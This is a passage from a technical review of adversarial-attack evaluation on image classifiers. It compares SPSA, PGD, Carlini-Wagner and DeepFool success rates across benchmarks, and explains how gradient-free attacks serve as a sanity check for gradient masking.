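| MAIL | 60.49% | 51.45% | 59.25% | −1.24 | 7.80 |
| LOAT | 58.67% | 55.70% | 60.27% | 1.60 | 4.57 |
| AT-SDI | 56.78% | 57.49% | 62.46% | 5.68 | 4.97 |
| AT-SDI with AWP | 60.15% | 60.30% | 65.56% | 5.41 | 5.26 |

Across all 13 networks, SPSA's gap to the CW-loss attack ranged from 4.4 to 7.8 points and averaged 5.6. Its gap to PGD ranged from −1.2 to 5.7 points and averaged 3.5. Much of the extra variation seems to come from PGD's cross-entropy loss. On MAIL, switching PGD to the Carlini-Wagner loss reduced robust accuracy by nine points, so ordinary PGD was weak there and SPSA beat it. MART and LOAT also had small gaps to PGD, and the switch reduced robust accuracy by 3.6 points on MART and 3.0 on LOAT. The gap to PGD was largest on AT-SDI, where cross-entropy was the better loss.

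Uesato and colleagues' version of SPSA minimises the margin loss, so the CW-loss column is the closer comparison. That comparison mainly shows how much estimating the gradient lowers SPSA's success rate, while the comparison with PGD also reflects a difference in loss.

It can be hard to tell from accuracy gaps how often SPSA succeeds. The network trained with standard adversarial training had a clean accuracy of 86.23%. Of the images it classified correctly before the attack, SPSA succeeded on 29.2%, PGD on 34.7% and the CW-loss attack on 36.3%. Across the 13 networks, SPSA succeeded 78% to 85% as often as the CW-loss attack on correctly classified images.

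Together with the results from 2018 and 2019, this supports a typical range for one setting: on 15 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255, SPSA left robust accuracy 3.8 to 7.8 points higher than PGD with a margin-based loss. All these runs used at least 256 samples and 40 iterations. The range doesn't apply to other budgets, other kinds of model or much shorter SPSA runs.

### Why so few comparisons with Carlini-Wagner are valid

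Direct comparisons between SPSA and the minimum-norm Carlini-Wagner attack are scarce. Evaluators usually run SPSA at a fixed l-infinity budget and Carlini-Wagner in l2 with no budget, so the accuracies they report for the two attacks often aren't directly comparable.

*Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) reports accuracies for eight CIFAR-10 models, seven of which learned their image features without labels. CW reduced accuracy to at most 0.06% on every model, while accuracy under SPSA was between 55.7% and 80.7%. If CW was the usual minimum-norm attack, its near-total success is expected because it had no perturbation limit. In that case, the gap doesn't show that CW is the stronger attack.

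The SPSA runs do look weak next to FG-UAP, which the paper also tested. FG-UAP adds the same perturbation to every image and left accuracies of only 6.7% to 11.4%. SPSA can choose a different perturbation for each image, so a thorough SPSA attack should do at least as well at the same perturbation budget. Either SPSA had a much smaller budget, or it ran with too few samples or iterations.

Applying an l-infinity limit to Carlini-Wagner's l2 results afterwards doesn't fix the mismatch. On the toy classifier with two pixels, the shortest l2 perturbation changes one pixel by 0.096 and the other by 0.048. This counts as a failure under an l-infinity limit of 0.09, although changing both pixels by just over 0.08 would succeed. Carlini-Wagner would look weak only because it minimised a different norm. SPSA would be at the same disadvantage if an evaluator judged its l-infinity perturbations by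 their l2 length.

A valid comparison of SPSA and Carlini-Wagner requires the same norm for both attacks. The evaluator can then measure the share of Carlini-Wagner perturbations that fall within SPSA's budget, or run PGD with the Carlini-Wagner loss at that budget, as in the comparison of 13 networks.

### How the gap changes with the budget

*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) compared SPSA with PGD over a wide range of budgets. The table covers one of the paper's similarity-based classifiers, a support vector machine with a Laplacian kernel. The two datasets, FashionMNIST (clothing) and KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters), contain 28 by 28 greyscale images. SPSA used 16 samples, and PGD used an automatically chosen step size.

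| Budget | FashionMNIST: PGD | SPSA | Gap | KMNIST: PGD | SPSA | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 88.39% | 89.17% | 0.78 | 89.87% | 90.27% | 0.40 |
| 4/255 | 82.18% | 86.76% | 4.58 | 87.34% | 89.43% | 2.09 |
| 8/255 | 69.11% | 82.87% | 13.76 | 82.89% | 88.32% | 5.43 |
| 12/255 | 55.21% | 78.20% | 22.99 | 76.84% | 87.02% | 10.18 |
| 20/255 | 34.76% | 66.61% | 31.85 | 60.43% | 83.66% | 23.23 |
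| 32/255 | 12.67% | 49.28% | 36.61 | 26.91% | 76.26% | 49.35 |
| 40/255 | 4.50% | 40.51% | 36.01 | 11.37% | 69.24% | 57.87 |
| 55/255 | 0.27% | 26.59% | 26.32 | 0.91% | 51.21% | 50.30 |

The gap between SPSA's and PGD's success rates is zero when the budget is zero, because neither attack can do anything, and it is zero again once the budget is large enough for both to succeed on every image. In between, it depends on how many images PGD succeeds on and SPSA doesn't. The same two attacks can therefore differ by less than one percentage point or by almost 58.

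Comparing the budgets needed to reach the same accuracy gives a steadier measure. On KMNIST, SPSA at 32/255 left 76.3% accuracy, about the same as PGD at 12/255. Interpolating between the rows shows that on both datasets, at every SPSA budget from 2/255 upwards, SPSA needed 2.0 to 2.8 times PGD's budget to reach the same accuracy.

Noisy steps can explain this. Suppose each step moves a pixel by a tenth of the budget, the step size in this study, and the estimated gradient has the correct sign for that pixel with probability p. On a linear loss, PGD always moves the pixel in the correct direction until it reaches the edge of the budget. SPSA moves the pixel back and forth, and the projection stops it at either edge. In the long run, the pixel is p/(1 − p) times as likely to be at a given position as at the position one step less useful to the attacker.

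The cosine for these images is about 0.14 with 16 random vectors, which makes p about 0.545 if the gradient entries are roughly normally distributed. The pixel's average position is then 54% of the way to the useful edge. On a linear loss, SPSA would lower the margin by as much as PGD would with 54% of the budget. The observed 36% to 50% is somewhat lower, but the calculation favours SPSA by assuming a fixed gradient and unlimited iterations.

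### Samples, iterations and dimension

The same study used 32 samples for its kernel logistic regression models, which differ from the support vector machine in their training loss. With the same Laplacian kernel and SPSA budgets of 20/255 to 40/255, SPSA needed only about 1.4 to 1.5 times PGD's budget to reach the same accuracy. For 32 samples, the pixel calculation predicts 67% of the budget, or a ratio of 1.5. The largest gap was 11.2 points on FashionMNIST and 30.2 on KMNIST, compared with 36.6 and 57.9 for the support vector machine. The models differ too, so the extra samples may not explain the whole improvement.

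Increasing the number of samples can bring SPSA's success rate close to PGD's. On a CIFAR-10 defence at 8/255, *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness* (2019) found that accuracy under SPSA approached accuracy under PGD as the batch size rose to 8,192. The PGD attacks included runs of only ten steps, so this doesn't show that SPSA matched the strongest available attack.

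Noisy steps make slow progress, so the number of iterations matters. With p = 0.545, a pixel gains only about 0.09 of a step per iteration on average. If each step is a tenth of the budget, the pixel needs about 60 iterations to get 54% of the way to the edge. Larger steps would get it there sooner, but a few wrong ones could more easily undo the progress. More iterations can therefore make up for some noise, but only if the step size lets progress accumulate.

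*Standard-Deviation-Inspired Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness* also tested ten adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks on Tiny ImageNet, whose 64 by 64 colour images have four times as many pixel values as those in CIFAR-10. Quadrupling the number of pixel values roughly halves the cosine when there are far fewer random vectors than pixel values. With 256 random vectors, it would fall from 0.28 on CIFAR-10 to 0.14 on Tiny ImageNet, but the effect on success rates may be much smaller.

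SPSA left accuracies of 26.7% to 29.1% on these networks, which were 2.1 to 4.6 points higher than under PGD and 4.8 to 9.6 points higher than under the CW-loss attack. On images first classified correctly, SPSA's success rate was 69% to 84% of the CW-loss attack's, a slightly lower ratio than on CIFAR-10. The networks and datasets differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dimension. It suggests, however, that SPSA can remain useful when each gradient estimate is poor, if it takes enough steps.

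SPSA's success can depend more on the distance to the decision boundary than on the accuracy of its gradient estimate. In tests by Uesato and colleagues, SPSA reduced an undefended ImageNet network to 0% accuracy even though the cosine similarity between its estimate and the true gradient was only 0.23. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the similarity was about 0.85, but SPSA still fell four points short of PGD.

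### Generative classifiers

SPSA did far worse on the models tested in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* (Li, Bradshaw and Sharma, 2019). A generative classifier models what images of each class look like, then picks the class that makes the given image most probable. The four models differ in how they connect the image, the class and a set of hidden variables. The attacks on MNIST had a budget of 0.3, and SPSA was run on 1,000 random test images. The other dataset contained only the aeroplanes and frogs from CIFAR-10. Attacks on it had a budget of 0.05 and used images that every model classified correctly before the attack.

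| Model | MNIST: PGD | SPSA | Gap | Aeroplanes and frogs: PGD | SPSA | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GFZ | 4.0% | 68.2% | 64.2 | 67.7% | 96.4% | 28.7 |
| GBZ | 29.7% | 79.0% | 49.3 | 83.9% | 95.2% | 11.3 |
| GBY | 7.4% | 71.0% | 63.6 | 67.9% | 96.4% | 28.5 |
| GFY | 2.3% | 55.9% | 53.6 | 67.3% | 96.3% | 29.0 |

SPSA succeeded on fewer than 5% of the aeroplane and frog images, while PGD succeeded on 16% to 33%. Li and colleagues concluded that gradient masking was unlikely to explain the models' robustness, because attacks using exact gradients had worked better than SPSA.

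Randomness in the classifiers may explain part of the large gap. The classifiers estimate each class's probability from ten random draws of the hidden variables, and SPSA's small finite-difference step magnifies this noise, as it does on any randomised model. If the noise was the main cause, averaging over more draws or using more samples should have improved SPSA considerably.

Li and colleagues also ran Carlini-Wagner, but in l2, and reported accuracy and average distortion at five values of the constant c, from 0.1 to 1,000. The SPSA results are in l-infinity, so the two sets of results can't be compared to see which attack was stronger.

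### Computational cost

One PGD step needs one gradient, which usually takes about as much compute as three forward passes. An SPSA step with 8,192 random vectors needs 16,384 forward passes, about as much compute as 5,500 PGD steps.

The next table compares complete attacks on one image. It includes *Towards Rapid and Robust Adversarial Training with One-Step Attacks* (2020), which used SPSA to test models for gradient masking. The figures assume that each sample is one random vector and that SPSA doesn't stop early. If a sample is instead one evaluated input, as in the CleverHans documentation, SPSA evaluates half as many inputs.

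| Study | SPSA samples and iterations | SPSA forward passes | PGD gradients | SPSA cost relative to PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* | 8,192 × 40 | 655,360 | 4,000 | about 55 times |
| *Towards Rapid and Robust Adversarial Training with One-Step Attacks* | 2,048 × 100 | 409,600 | 50 | about 2,700 times |
| *Standard-Deviation-Inspired Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness* | 256 × 100 | 51,200 | 20 | about 850 times |

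The first ratio is much lower because that PGD attack used 20 restarts of 200 steps. SPSA still left a higher robust accuracy despite using about 55 times as much computation. SPSA's forward passes within a step are independent, so a graphics card can run many at once, and the difference in running time may be smaller than the difference in computation.

Shorter SPSA runs take less computation but are less reliable. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness on Document Image Classification* (2023) used 20 iterations with 40 perturbed copies of each image per iteration. SPSA took 40 times as long per adversarial example as iterative gradient attacks. At a perturbation budget of 0.10, it reduced average accuracy to 2.5% on undefended EfficientNet models but only to 39.7% on undefended ResNet models. Accuracy on the adversarially trained versions was 88.0% and 85.1%, respectively.

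Giving PGD as much computation as SPSA wouldn't necessarily widen the gap much. In the 2019 evaluation, 200 steps with 20 restarts slightly outperformed 100 steps with 1,000 restarts, even though the latter used 25 times as many gradients. Targeting each class in turn improved the attack more than repeating the untargeted search.

SPSA's heavy computation also limits how many images evaluators test. *Towards Rapid and Robust Adversarial Training with One-Step Attacks* ran SPSA on only 1,000 random images per dataset for this reason. If an evaluator compares SPSA on such a sample with PGD on a full test set of 10,000, the measured gap has a standard error of about 1.7 points when accuracies are near 50%. A true gap of four points could appear as one point or seven. Comparing both attacks on the same 1,000 images removes most of this error without any extra SPSA runs.

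## DeepFool's success rates compared with PGD and Carlini-Wagner

With no limit on the perturbation, DeepFool, PGD and Carlini-Wagner all change the label of nearly every image. DeepFool usually needs a larger change, so its success rate falls behind only when the evaluator limits the perturbation's size. The gap depends heavily on the model. In the most thorough benchmark, DeepFool matches Carlini-Wagner on one network and is almost useless on another.

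### Carlini and Wagner's own comparison

In the 2016 paper that introduced their l2 attack, Carlini and Wagner compared it with DeepFool. They implemented DeepFool themselves and ran both attacks on 1,000 images from each of three datasets. DeepFool can produce any wrong label, so they ran their targeted attack against every wrong class and kept the result closest to the original image. On ImageNet they tried only 100 of the 1,000 classes, chosen at random. The table gives mean l2 distances.

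| Dataset | Carlini-Wagner | DeepFool | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.36 | 2.11 | 1.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.85 | 5.0 |
| ImageNet | 0.32 | 0.91 | 2.8 |

Both attacks succeeded on every image, so a table of success rates would have shown no difference between them.

The fivefold gap on CIFAR-10 may be slightly too large. The network classified only 80% of images correctly, and Carlini and Wagner's attack needs no change for an image the network already misclassifies, so these images add zeros to the attack's mean. If DeepFool's mean didn't include the same zeros, a fair ratio would be about 4. On ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner used only images that the network first classified correctly. Trying more target classes there could only have shortened their attack's perturbations, so the ImageNet ratio may be too small.

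On networks trained with defensive distillation, DeepFool found no adversarial examples, while Carlini-Wagner always succeeded. Carlini and Wagner traced DeepFool's failure to saturated softmax probabilities, a problem that a version using logits should avoid. The gap in success rate therefore came from DeepFool's use of softmax probabilities rather than from its geometric approach.

Carlini-Wagner needed much more computation to find its shorter perturbations. Carlini and Wagner estimated that their l2 and l-infinity attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones. They declined to publish exact times because they had parallelized only some of the attacks.

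### Five CIFAR-10 models under the same limit

Those results come from tests on old networks, run by the designers of the winning attack. AttackBench offers better evidence. Cinà and colleagues ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks with a limit of 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. They designed several of the top-ranked attacks, but not DeepFool, PGD or Carlini-Wagner. They kept each library's default settings but shortened Carlini-Wagner's search to fit the limit.

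They attacked the full CIFAR-10 test set on five models, chosen to cover very different kinds of defence.

| Model | Defence | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | None (a standard WRN-28-10) | about 95% |
| Certified | Training that makes it easier to prove that no small change can fool the network | about 39% |
| Confidence-calibrated | Adversarial training that teaches the network to be unsure about perturbed images | about 90% |
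| k-winners-take-all | Each layer keeps its k largest activations and sets the rest to zero | about 65% |
| Adversarially trained | Adversarial training with extra images from a generative model | about 92% |

The next table gives l2 optimality scores for the Foolbox versions of the three attacks. The score measures how close an attack comes to the smallest perturbations that any tested attack found, and 100 is the best possible score.

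| Model | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner | PGD | DeepFool's score as a share of Carlini-Wagner's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 67.2 | 95.8 | 93.6 | 70% |
| Certified | 57.6 | 58.3 | 60.6 | 99% |
| Confidence-calibrated | 27.1 | 77.0 | 87.3 | 35% |
| k-winners-take-all | 0.9 | 67.3 | 70.6 | 1% |
| Adversarially trained | 50.0 | 94.4 | 86.4 | 53% |
| Average | 40.6 | 78.6 | 79.7 | 52% |

The last column also compares success rates, because an attack's score is proportional to the share of images it newly breaks, averaged over all budgets from zero to ε₀, the largest distance that the best attacks needed for any image. So on the undefended network, DeepFool broke about 70% as many images as Carlini-Wagner over that range of budgets. The ratio at a particular budget could be higher or lower.

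DeepFool's average of 40.6 doesn't describe any of the five models well. Without the k-winners-take-all network, DeepFool would average 50.5 and Carlini-Wagner 81.4. The choice of library also matters, but it doesn't change the order of the averages. The five implementations of Carlini-Wagner averaged between 65 and 82, and the five of PGD between 55 and 83. The best of the three DeepFool implementations averaged 40.7.

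Some of the published scores are suspect, however. Torchattacks' version of APGD, the improved PGD in AutoAttack, made one forward pass and no backward passes, so it can't have used gradients to change an image. Its success rates, such as 5.2% on the undefended network, appear to count only images that the model misclassified before the attack. The formula would give such an attack a score of 0, but the tables list 66.2 on the undefended network and 70.9 on the adversarially trained one. Scores therefore seem too high for attacks that fail on many images.

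This matters little for the Foolbox comparison on four of the models, because all three attacks succeeded on at least 99% of images with no limit on the perturbation. But on the certified model, DeepFool failed on 7.2% of all images, or nearly a fifth of those the model first classified correctly, so its score may be too high and its tie with Carlini-Wagner may not be real.

### Why the gap varies so much

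On the undefended network, DeepFool, as usual, overshoots the decision boundary and crosses it at a slant instead of taking the shortest route. Carlini-Wagner corrects both errors by continuing to reduce the distance from the original input after the label has changed.

DeepFool can score 67 out of 100 with perturbations that average twice the length of the smallest known ones. Suppose the model classifies every image correctly before the attack, the smallest known perturbations average a quarter of ε₀, and DeepFool's average half of ε₀. The score is then (1 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.25), or about 67 out of 100.

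DeepFool's score falls to 50 on the adversarially trained network, while Carlini-Wagner's stays at 94. This doesn't prove that DeepFool's perturbations are further from minimal on robust models. If the smallest known perturbations averaged 40% of ε₀, DeepFool would score 50 with perturbations only 1.75 times as long as those. In the SuperDeepFool tests, DeepFool's relative error was smaller on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks than on a standard one. A smaller relative error can still cause more failures if many images need perturbations close to the budget.

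DeepFool probably does poorly against the confidence-calibrated network because of how it chooses its step size, which is the true class's lead divided by the length of the lead's gradient. The network is trained to make the class probabilities more equal as the perturbation grows, so the lead can become very small well before the label changes. If the lead also stops falling, its gradient becomes small too. With a lead of 0.1 and a gradient of length 0.01, DeepFool takes a step of length 10, however close the boundary is.

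PGD doesn't have this problem, because it discards the gradient's length and takes steps of a set size. Cinà and colleagues found that nearly all the top-ranked attacks normalise or project the gradient so that its original length doesn't affect the step size. The attacks in first place all shortened their steps as the search went on, whereas DeepFool's step grows when the gradient shrinks.

DeepFool fails more badly on the k-winners-take-all network. A tiny change to the image can alter which activations survive in each layer, which makes the output jump, so the gradient is accurate only very close to the image. DeepFool uses that gradient to extrapolate to the decision boundary. The step is so long that it nearly always changes the label, but the perturbation is far larger than necessary. With a score of 0.9, DeepFool's distances, capped at ε₀, must average at least 99% of ε₀ over the images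 the network originally classified correctly.

FAB is Croce and Hein's improvement on DeepFool. It uses the same kind of linear approximation, so it helps isolate the cause. The original FAB code scored between 93 and 97 on the undefended, confidence-calibrated and adversarially trained networks, but only 1.4 on k-winners-take-all. FAB also pulls back towards the original image, but this doesn't help much if the linear approximation gives the wrong boundary.

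PGD and Carlini-Wagner follow the same unreliable gradients, but they take hundreds of small steps and compute a new gradient at each step, so many of the errors can cancel. The five Carlini-Wagner implementations scored between 58 and 79 on this network. The implementation with the lowest score succeeded on only 37% of images without a limit, so its score may be too high, while the one with the highest score succeeded on 95%.

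DeepFool nearly matches Carlini-Wagner on the certified network because Carlini-Wagner does much worse there than usual. Carlini-Wagner's score drops from 95.8 on the undefended network to 58.3, while DeepFool's drops from 67.2 to 57.6. The best attack on the certified network, another minimum-norm attack called DDN, scores 88.7, so DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner both missed many closer adversarial examples.

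Carlini-Wagner may have performed poorly because certified training limits how much small changes in the input can change the outputs. Its penalty for correct classification then pushes the input only weakly towards the boundary unless the constant c is large, and the search for c has to fit within the 2,000 passes. Other libraries' results are consistent with this. With Torchattacks' version, the model misclassified only 73% of images, even with no limit on the perturbation. It already misclassified about 61%, so the attack succeeded on fewer than a third of the rest.

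### Results in l-infinity

DeepFool also performs worse than PGD in l-infinity, the norm evaluators most often use with PGD. The table gives Foolbox's scores for both attacks and for single-step FGSM.

| Model | DeepFool | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 67.0 | 56.2 | 95.4 |
| Certified | 79.5 | 84.1 | 93.4 |
| Confidence-calibrated | 27.0 | 62.1 | 96.5 |
| k-winners-take-all | 0.9 | 51.8 | 76.0 |
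| Adversarially trained | 59.7 | 60.3 | 94.6 |
| Average | 46.8 | 62.9 | 91.2 |

Averaged over budgets, DeepFool broke 70% as many images as PGD on the undefended network and 63% as many on the adversarially trained one. It came closest to PGD on the certified network, at 85%. A single FGSM step also works unusually well on that network, which suggests that the network is nearly linear over the distances that matter in this norm. DeepFool's linear approximation should be most accurate under those conditions.

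DeepFool scored lower than FGSM on four of the five models, whereas DeepFool's designers found the opposite in 2015. Unlike the designers, Cinà and colleagues searched for the smallest successful ε for each image, which removes much of FGSM's disadvantage. In l2, DeepFool still scored higher than Foolbox's single-step attack on every model except k-winners-take-all, though by only 1.5 points on the confidence-calibrated network.

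The l-infinity version of Carlini-Wagner is a less reliable benchmark than the l2 version. AdvLib's l-infinity implementation averaged 63 and scored below DeepFool on three models. The label on a Carlini-Wagner result should therefore include the norm as well as the loss.

### How much speed DeepFool gains

DeepFool's main advantage is that it stops early. The table shows the average number of passes and the reported run time for the l2 attacks on two of the networks.

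| Attack | Undefended: forward / backward passes | Time | Adversarially trained: forward / backward passes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool, original code | 4 / 24 | 32.9 s | 3 / 19 | 24.6 s |
| DeepFool, Foolbox | 81 / 80 | 21.2 s | 57 / 56 | 15.7 s |
| DeepFool, ART | 334 / 1,666 | 296.9 s | 329 / 1,643 | 317.8 s |
| Carlini-Wagner, Foolbox | 780 / 780 | 209.5 s | 771 / 771 | 215.0 s |
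| PGD, Foolbox | 1,000 / 990 | 433.9 s | 1,000 / 990 | 728.9 s |

The original code makes more backward than forward passes because each step needs gradients for several classes. Foolbox's version makes more passes in total but takes less time, probably because it processes many images at once. The two versions score identically on both networks, so the extra passes don't produce better adversarial examples.

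Foolbox's DeepFool was about 10 times as fast as Carlini-Wagner on the undefended network and 14 times as fast on the adversarially trained one. The comparison with PGD exaggerates DeepFool's advantage, because PGD's time covers runs at ten different budgets. At the same speed per pass, a single PGD run of about 100 steps on the undefended network would take around 43 seconds, roughly twice as long as DeepFool, while a 20-step run would be faster.

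DeepFool isn't always fast. On the certified network, Foolbox's version used an average of 998 forward and 997 backward passes, almost reaching the limit, and still failed on some images. ART's version reached the limit on three networks and came close on the adversarially trained one. It was also weaker, with an average score of 32.3 and an unlimited success rate of 84.9%.

Some equally fast attacks found much smaller perturbations in l-infinity. One of them, a trust-region attack, resembles DeepFool but limits each step to a distance over which its approximation seems accurate. AdvLib's implementation of it scored 84.9 on the undefended network with an average of 10 forward and 14 backward passes, while DeepFool scored 67.0 with about 48 of each. On the adversarially trained network, a variant of the attack scored 91.4 with 42 forward and 23 backward passes. The attack was less reliable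 in l2, where both variants failed on more than 60% of images from the adversarially trained network.

### A study that ranks DeepFool first

AttackBench's ranking seems to conflict with *Testing the limits* (Zarras, 2025), where DeepFool caused the largest and most consistent drops in performance. The study used the ART library to run FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner five times on each of five undefended networks. The table gives the rise in the misclassification rate, in percentage points, for PGD, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner.

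| Network | MNIST: PGD | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner | CIFAR-10: PGD | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 33 | 91 | 11 | 32 | 27 | 12 |
| LeNet | 1 | 93 | 6 | 37 | 27 | 18 |
| Simple convolutional | 86 | 72 | 86 | 43 | 44 | 45 |
| MobileNetV2 | 3 | 96 | 17 | 11 | 11 | 5 |
| VGG11 | 15 | 93 | 2 | 38 | 31 | 15 |
| Average | 28 | 89 | 24 | 32 | 28 | 19 |

DeepFool leads by a very wide margin on MNIST. It also leads on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, with an average rise of 73 points against 49 for PGD and 45 for Carlini-Wagner. It is slightly behind PGD on CIFAR-10.

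PGD's perturbation was capped at a fixed ε, while the settings that Zarras lists for DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner include no limit, so DeepFool could keep going until the label changed. PGD's 1-point rise on LeNet may mean only that ε was too small for that network. Zarras also observed that DeepFool's changes were easier to see than those of the other attacks, which is usually a worse result for a minimum-norm attack.

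The attacks differed in how much they lowered the network's confidence in the true class. On the simple convolutional network with MNIST, PGD reduced accuracy by 86 points and the average probability of the true class by 84, so its adversarial examples left the network confidently wrong. On the fully connected network, DeepFool reduced accuracy by 91 points but the true class's probability by only 53. Its images ended close to the decision boundary, as DeepFool is designed to do, although such perturbations can still be much longer than the shortest one.

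Carlini-Wagner's poor results suggest a faulty or incomplete run. With no limit on the perturbation, it should succeed on nearly every image against an undefended network, as it did in its designers' tests. Here it raised VGG11's misclassification rate on MNIST by only 2 points. The ART library can't fully explain this, because its Carlini-Wagner code succeeded on 99.5% of images against AttackBench's undefended network. Too few iterations or a badly chosen learning rate would be a more likely cause.

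Zarras acknowledges that fixed settings may have weakened some of the attacks, but suggests that Carlini-Wagner did little damage to simple models because it doesn't rely heavily on gradients. That explanation is doubtful, because the attack uses a gradient at every step. In PeerJ's *Review History*, one reviewer asked for the missing attack settings, and another noted that the lack of public code made the research harder to replicate.

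DeepFool's smaller effect on CIFAR-10 may also come from the study's use of the drop in accuracy to measure success, since DeepFool can move misclassified images into their correct class. For example, if a model classifies 60% of images correctly and DeepFool changes every label, half of the misclassified images might move into their true class. Accuracy would then fall by only 40 points, to 20%, even though DeepFool fooled the model on every image it had classified correctly.

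These results therefore can't establish that DeepFool is stronger than PGD or Carlini-Wagner. To compare the three attacks, an evaluator could record perturbation sizes in one norm and count how many of DeepFool's and Carlini-Wagner's perturbations fall within PGD's budget.

### A study that fixes the budget

In *Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Attack Families on CNN Classifiers*, Paliwal tested the same four attacks on MNIST at budgets of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.10 in l-infinity and l2. Fixed budgets are a better basis for comparing success rates, and the ranking changes. Paliwal names PGD at 0.03 as the strongest attack, which cut an undefended network's accuracy from 99% to 50%. This headline result comes without matching figures for DeepFool or Carlini-Wagner, so it doesn't show how large PGD's lead was.

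Accuracy under PGD is also surprisingly low for such a small budget. Carlini and Wagner needed an average l-infinity change of 0.13 to fool an MNIST network with 99.5% clean accuracy, more than four times the 0.03 budget that halved the accuracy of Paliwal's network. Adversarial training raised accuracy at 0.03 to only 72%, while Mądry and colleagues kept 89.3% against PGD with 20 restarts and a budget ten times as large. If the budget was in l-infinity, either Paliwal's networks were unusually fragile or the code measured ε on a different scale.

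Paliwal wrote all four attacks from scratch, without Foolbox or ART, so it is especially important to check them against a standard implementation before using their success rates to rank DeepFool. PGD's results can also be checked against each other. Every perturbation allowed at 0.03 is also allowed at 0.10 in the same norm, so PGD should succeed at least as often at the larger budget. A lower success rate there would mean that its search missed perturbations that work.

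## What it shows when a weak attack wins or loses

Evaluators who run SPSA alongside PGD expect SPSA to have the lower success rate. If its rate is higher, they suspect a fault in the PGD run or in the model's gradients. Many also conclude that the gradients are sound when SPSA's rate is lower, but this inference is much weaker than inferring a fault from a higher rate.

### The argument behind the check

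Carlini and colleagues justify the check by comparing what the two attackers can do. In full, the argument is:

1. An attacker with white-box access can run any attack that a black-box attacker can, including SPSA.
2. The best white-box attack therefore succeeds on every image on which SPSA succeeds, given the same model and budget.
3. If SPSA succeeds on an image where a PGD run failed, that PGD run was not the best white-box attack.

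All three steps are correct, but the conclusion hardly needs the first two. If SPSA finds a valid adversarial example for an image on which PGD failed, that alone proves PGD missed one. The share of images on which only SPSA succeeded is therefore a lower bound on how much PGD overstated robust accuracy.

Evaluators usually want to draw the stronger conclusion that the model masks its gradients. This also requires assuming that PGD would have found the example if the gradients had been informative. Steps 1 and 2 concern the best white-box attack, so they don't support this assumption about PGD. No choice of step size, loss or number of iterations turns PGD into SPSA, which compares the model's outputs at two separate points. An attack that runs both PGD and SPSA and keeps any success can never do worse than SPSA.

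PGD should usually beat SPSA when the loss is smooth, because it uses the exact gradient rather than a noisy estimate. But SPSA can win for reasons other than gradient masking. PGD may have taken too few steps or maximised an unsuitable loss. On the network trained with MAIL, for example, SPSA beat 20-step PGD but lost once PGD used the Carlini-Wagner loss. The SPSA result may also be wrong, perhaps because the code exceeded the budget or skipped part of the defence. An evaluator should check SPSA's adversarial examples on the complete model before concluding that the defence masks gradients.

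Average success rates can hide images on which a weak attack succeeds and a stronger one fails. Suppose PGD succeeds on 500 of 1,000 images and SPSA on 460. If 60 of SPSA's successes are on images where PGD failed, the two attacks together succeed on 560, and the 50% robust accuracy measured with PGD was at least six points too high. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the attacks image by image. They expect very few images on which only the gradient-free attack succeeds, and advise looking for what those images have in common.

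A few such images can be due to chance, because the two searches start at different random points and take different routes. They made up 0.2% of the total on the adversarially trained network that Uesato and colleagues tested. If a second PGD run from new random starts adds as many successes as SPSA does, SPSA's extra successes are not evidence of masking, although the first PGD run needed more restarts.

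### Two defences that SPSA broke

In 2018, Uesato and colleagues used SPSA to break two published defences. One compresses each image as a JPEG before passing it to an ImageNet classifier. They first ran PGD on the undefended classifier, aiming for confident errors within a perturbation budget of 2/255. The resulting images reduced that classifier's accuracy to 0%, but the defended model still classified 15% of them correctly. They then ran SPSA on the compression and classifier together, which reduced the defended model's accuracy to 0%.

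The other defence, PixelDefend, uses a generative model that estimates how probable an image is. Before classification, it changes each pixel value by up to 16/255 to make the image more probable, in an attempt to remove any attack. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, PixelDefend kept 75% accuracy against FGSM examples made on the undefended network. SPSA reduced this to about 10%. Uesato and colleagues had enough compute to test only 100 images, so the standard error is about three points. They warn that a search with more compute might find further adversarial examples.

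SPSA did not beat PGD on the complete model in either case, because the 15% and the 75% both come from transfer attacks. JPEG compression isn't differentiable, so standard PGD couldn't run through it, and PixelDefend's long purification process made the gradients vanish. These results are good evidence that SPSA can find adversarial examples when no gradient attack works, but they aren't examples of the comparison between SPSA and PGD that evaluators now use as a sanity check.

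The same paper broke other defences with gradient attacks.

| Defence | Accuracy in the original type of test | Attack that broke it | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 15% | SPSA on the complete model | 0% |
| PixelDefend | 75% | SPSA on the complete model | about 10% |
| Denoising network | 75% | PGD on the complete model | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 36% | Gradient descent with fresh random draws | 1% |

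The random-resizing defence randomly resizes and pads each image. Its designers had attacked an average over 21 fixed patterns, so their adversarial examples could be specific to those patterns. Uesato and colleagues drew a new pattern for each gradient step, so their attack minimised the average margin over all patterns.

A detector that flagged improbable images caught 99.7% of ordinary PGD examples while wrongly flagging 1% of clean images. When PGD also had to make the image more probable, the detector caught none.

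SPSA can therefore reveal a problem before evaluators know where the gradients fail. Once they know, they can often repair the gradient attack, which takes much less computation than SPSA. For example, if a preprocessing step returns nearly the same image, Carlini and colleagues suggest running it exactly on the forward pass but treating it as if it changed nothing when computing the gradient.

### SPSA, FGSM and PGD on 25 networks

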